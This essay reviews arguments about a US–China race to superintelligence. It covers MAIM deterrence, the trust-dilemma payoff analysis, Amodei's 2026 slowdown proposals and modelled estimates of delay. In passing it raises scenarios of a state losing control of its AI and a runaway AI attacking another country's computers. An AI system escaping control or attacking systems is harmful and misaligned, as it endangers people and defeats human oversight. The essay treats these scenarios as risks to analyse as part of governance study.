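Rivals that can't catch up could try to stop the leader instead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), on this possibility. They argue that if one state races for a monopoly on superintelligence, the others will feel threatened, because the leader could either lose control of its AI and endanger everyone or keep control and gain power over its rivals. The rivals will therefore disable the project, starting perhaps with covert cyberattacks and ending with strikes on data centres. By their reasoning, if every state expects this, none will try for a monopoly.

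*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes MAIM as a hyperactive form of mutually assured destruction with a constant danger of preemptive attack. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM it has to act before its rival has attacked anyone. It must therefore know what the rival is building and how close the rival is to finishing.

Katzke and Futerman think a state could hardly hide a superintelligence project, given its electricity use, supply chains and staff. Rivals would find it much harder to judge how close the project is to finishing. A software explosion could happen on chips that are already installed, so satellites might show nothing new. Companies also use new models internally for weeks before outsiders see them. Without spies inside the project, a rival might attack too early or too late.

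Rivals would find it hard to time an attack on the leader whether progress is fast or slow. In an abrupt takeoff, a government might have only a few weeks between the first clear warning and the arrival of superintelligence. In a gradual one, no single step looks dangerous enough to justify an attack. Sabotage would also delay the leader only until the damage was repaired, and for less time if the leader had copies of its model elsewhere.

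An attack could also start a wider war. Katzke and Futerman think a state might gamble that a limited strike would not escalate, and that non-nuclear options could make it more willing to strike. They cite a war game about AI races in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

Belief in a first-mover advantage can increase this danger even if the belief is false. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of artificial general intelligence. Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

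*AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, proposes that states set up a similar form of deterrence on purpose. In the plan, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. States also accept "mutually assured compute destruction". The plan answers the objections about detection and timing better than MAIM does, because rivals could see what everyone was doing and would have years to react. But states would have to agree to it first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, thinks a six-month lead could be enough to take over the world. Under the plan, nobody would have such a lead.

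### Is the race self-defeating?

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the belief in a decisive advantage, which some use to justify racing, is a reason not to race. Katzke and Futerman ask what would follow if superintelligence gave the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and if governments knew this.

China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. The United States might avoid an attack in three ways, but none of them helps the case for racing. If China hadn't noticed the importance of superintelligence, the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. If China held back because it thought it could win, the race would have to be close, and the United States would have no lead to use for work on safety. Better security wouldn't solve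 the problem, because if China couldn't keep up by stealing the research, it would have more reason to attack.

Winning the race would also be dangerous. To defeat every rival's army and AI, the American system would have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the project did keep control of the system, the few people in charge of the project could end American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

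Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to show restraint too. They illustrate it with these payoffs for one state:

| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the other state holds back, restraint is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1−p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine, so a state needs only a little trust in its rival to hold back. The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 8, p would have to be above one in three. If it were more than 10, racing would be better whatever the other state did, which would make this a prisoner's dilemma. People who think a victorious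 United States would keep both its AI and its democracy under control would give racing alone a high payoff.

Those who favor going ahead can also reply that the rival won't hold back. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If the United States considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, going ahead carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% risk. A treaty that cut the chance of Chinese superintelligence to 5% would make holding back the safer choice.

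*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* likewise finds that seeking a strategic advantage becomes more viable if powerful AI is close and cooperation looks unlikely. Companies can make the same argument about each other. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) supposed that things have an 80% chance of going well if a careful company builds advanced AI and a 60% chance if someone else does. On those numbers, the careful company would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. Even if a general halt were perfectly safe, stopping would make sense only if there were at least a 50% chance that the company's example would lead everyone else to stop.

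The dispute therefore depends largely on whether states could check that others were keeping an agreement. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and largely separate from the rest of the economy. This was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now, because the companies that come closest to superintelligence sell closely related models to the public. Inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary business in the same data centres. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

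### Pacing in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a three-step plan for slowing AI development. Every leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with China. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown.

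A coordinated slowdown would lengthen a time lead, the reverse of the process that undermined Kokotajlo's argument. If everyone halves their speed on the same day, a follower three months behind needs six months to reach the leader's present level. The capability gap stays the same, but the leader has twice as long to use it. Rivals also have twice as long to respond, and they can steal or copy more in that time if they can still do so at their usual speed.

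This gives followers a reason to distrust a leader who proposes to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had welcomed Amodei's plan. But Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

In his November essay, Amodei again rejected a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. Some readers suspected the delay was just a natural break between training runs.

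Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to help develop later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these measures would achieve. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

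| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months until AI research is fully automated, 3.5–5 months until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |

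The pretraining delay has so little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. During a waiting period, researchers can likewise keep using the previous AI model, which is only a little worse. Lifland thinks the model behind these figures slightly underestimates the pretraining delay's effect, and the figures are all medians or single results from that model, which is very uncertain.

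Some critics think all of this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop the car. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by serious negotiations with China. If those failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead.

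Others think Amodei is giving too much away, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The estimates suggest this criticism is wrong about the pretraining delay, which would set companies back two or three days. It is more plausible for the waiting period. If American companies waited 60 days and Chinese ones didn't, the 126-day delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down because it has so much more compute, but the extra compute helps only if it can make up for the lost time.

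Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He was less convinced by Anthropic's policy of staying at the front to set an example on safety, because staying there also draws other companies into the race. Amodei had conceded that the policy works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

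With its "Freedom of Action" strategy, RAND tries to plan without knowing who is right. According to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the strategy lists the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage among five main uncertainties. If the United States could gain such an advantage and keep it, RAND thinks it might make sense for the country to act alone and suppress other countries' projects. If the technology is bound to spread, no one will be able to dictate terms. Other options include a verified worldwide halt, joint development with China, and an American halt backed by threats to destroy foreign projects. RAND recommends spending on what several of these options would need, such as AI safety, knowledge of where compute is, ways to verify agreements, and plans for a crisis. Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles another of RAND's options, which relies on markets and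 fast progress to produce safety.

Keeping every option open makes diplomacy harder because one of the options is dominance, and China can't easily tell whether the United States is preparing for an agreement or for victory. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual one. An agreement that preserved the American lead, as Amodei wants, would be hard for the Chinese government to accept if it believes leads can be decisive.

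The two governments have so far agreed on something much smaller, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House took steps to set it up around the time of a Chinese state visit in September 2026, and Amodei welcomed the move. Although a hotline doesn't slow anyone's research, it could help prevent an accidental war if a runaway AI attacked Chinese computers and Beijing had to decide within hours whether Washington had ordered the attack.
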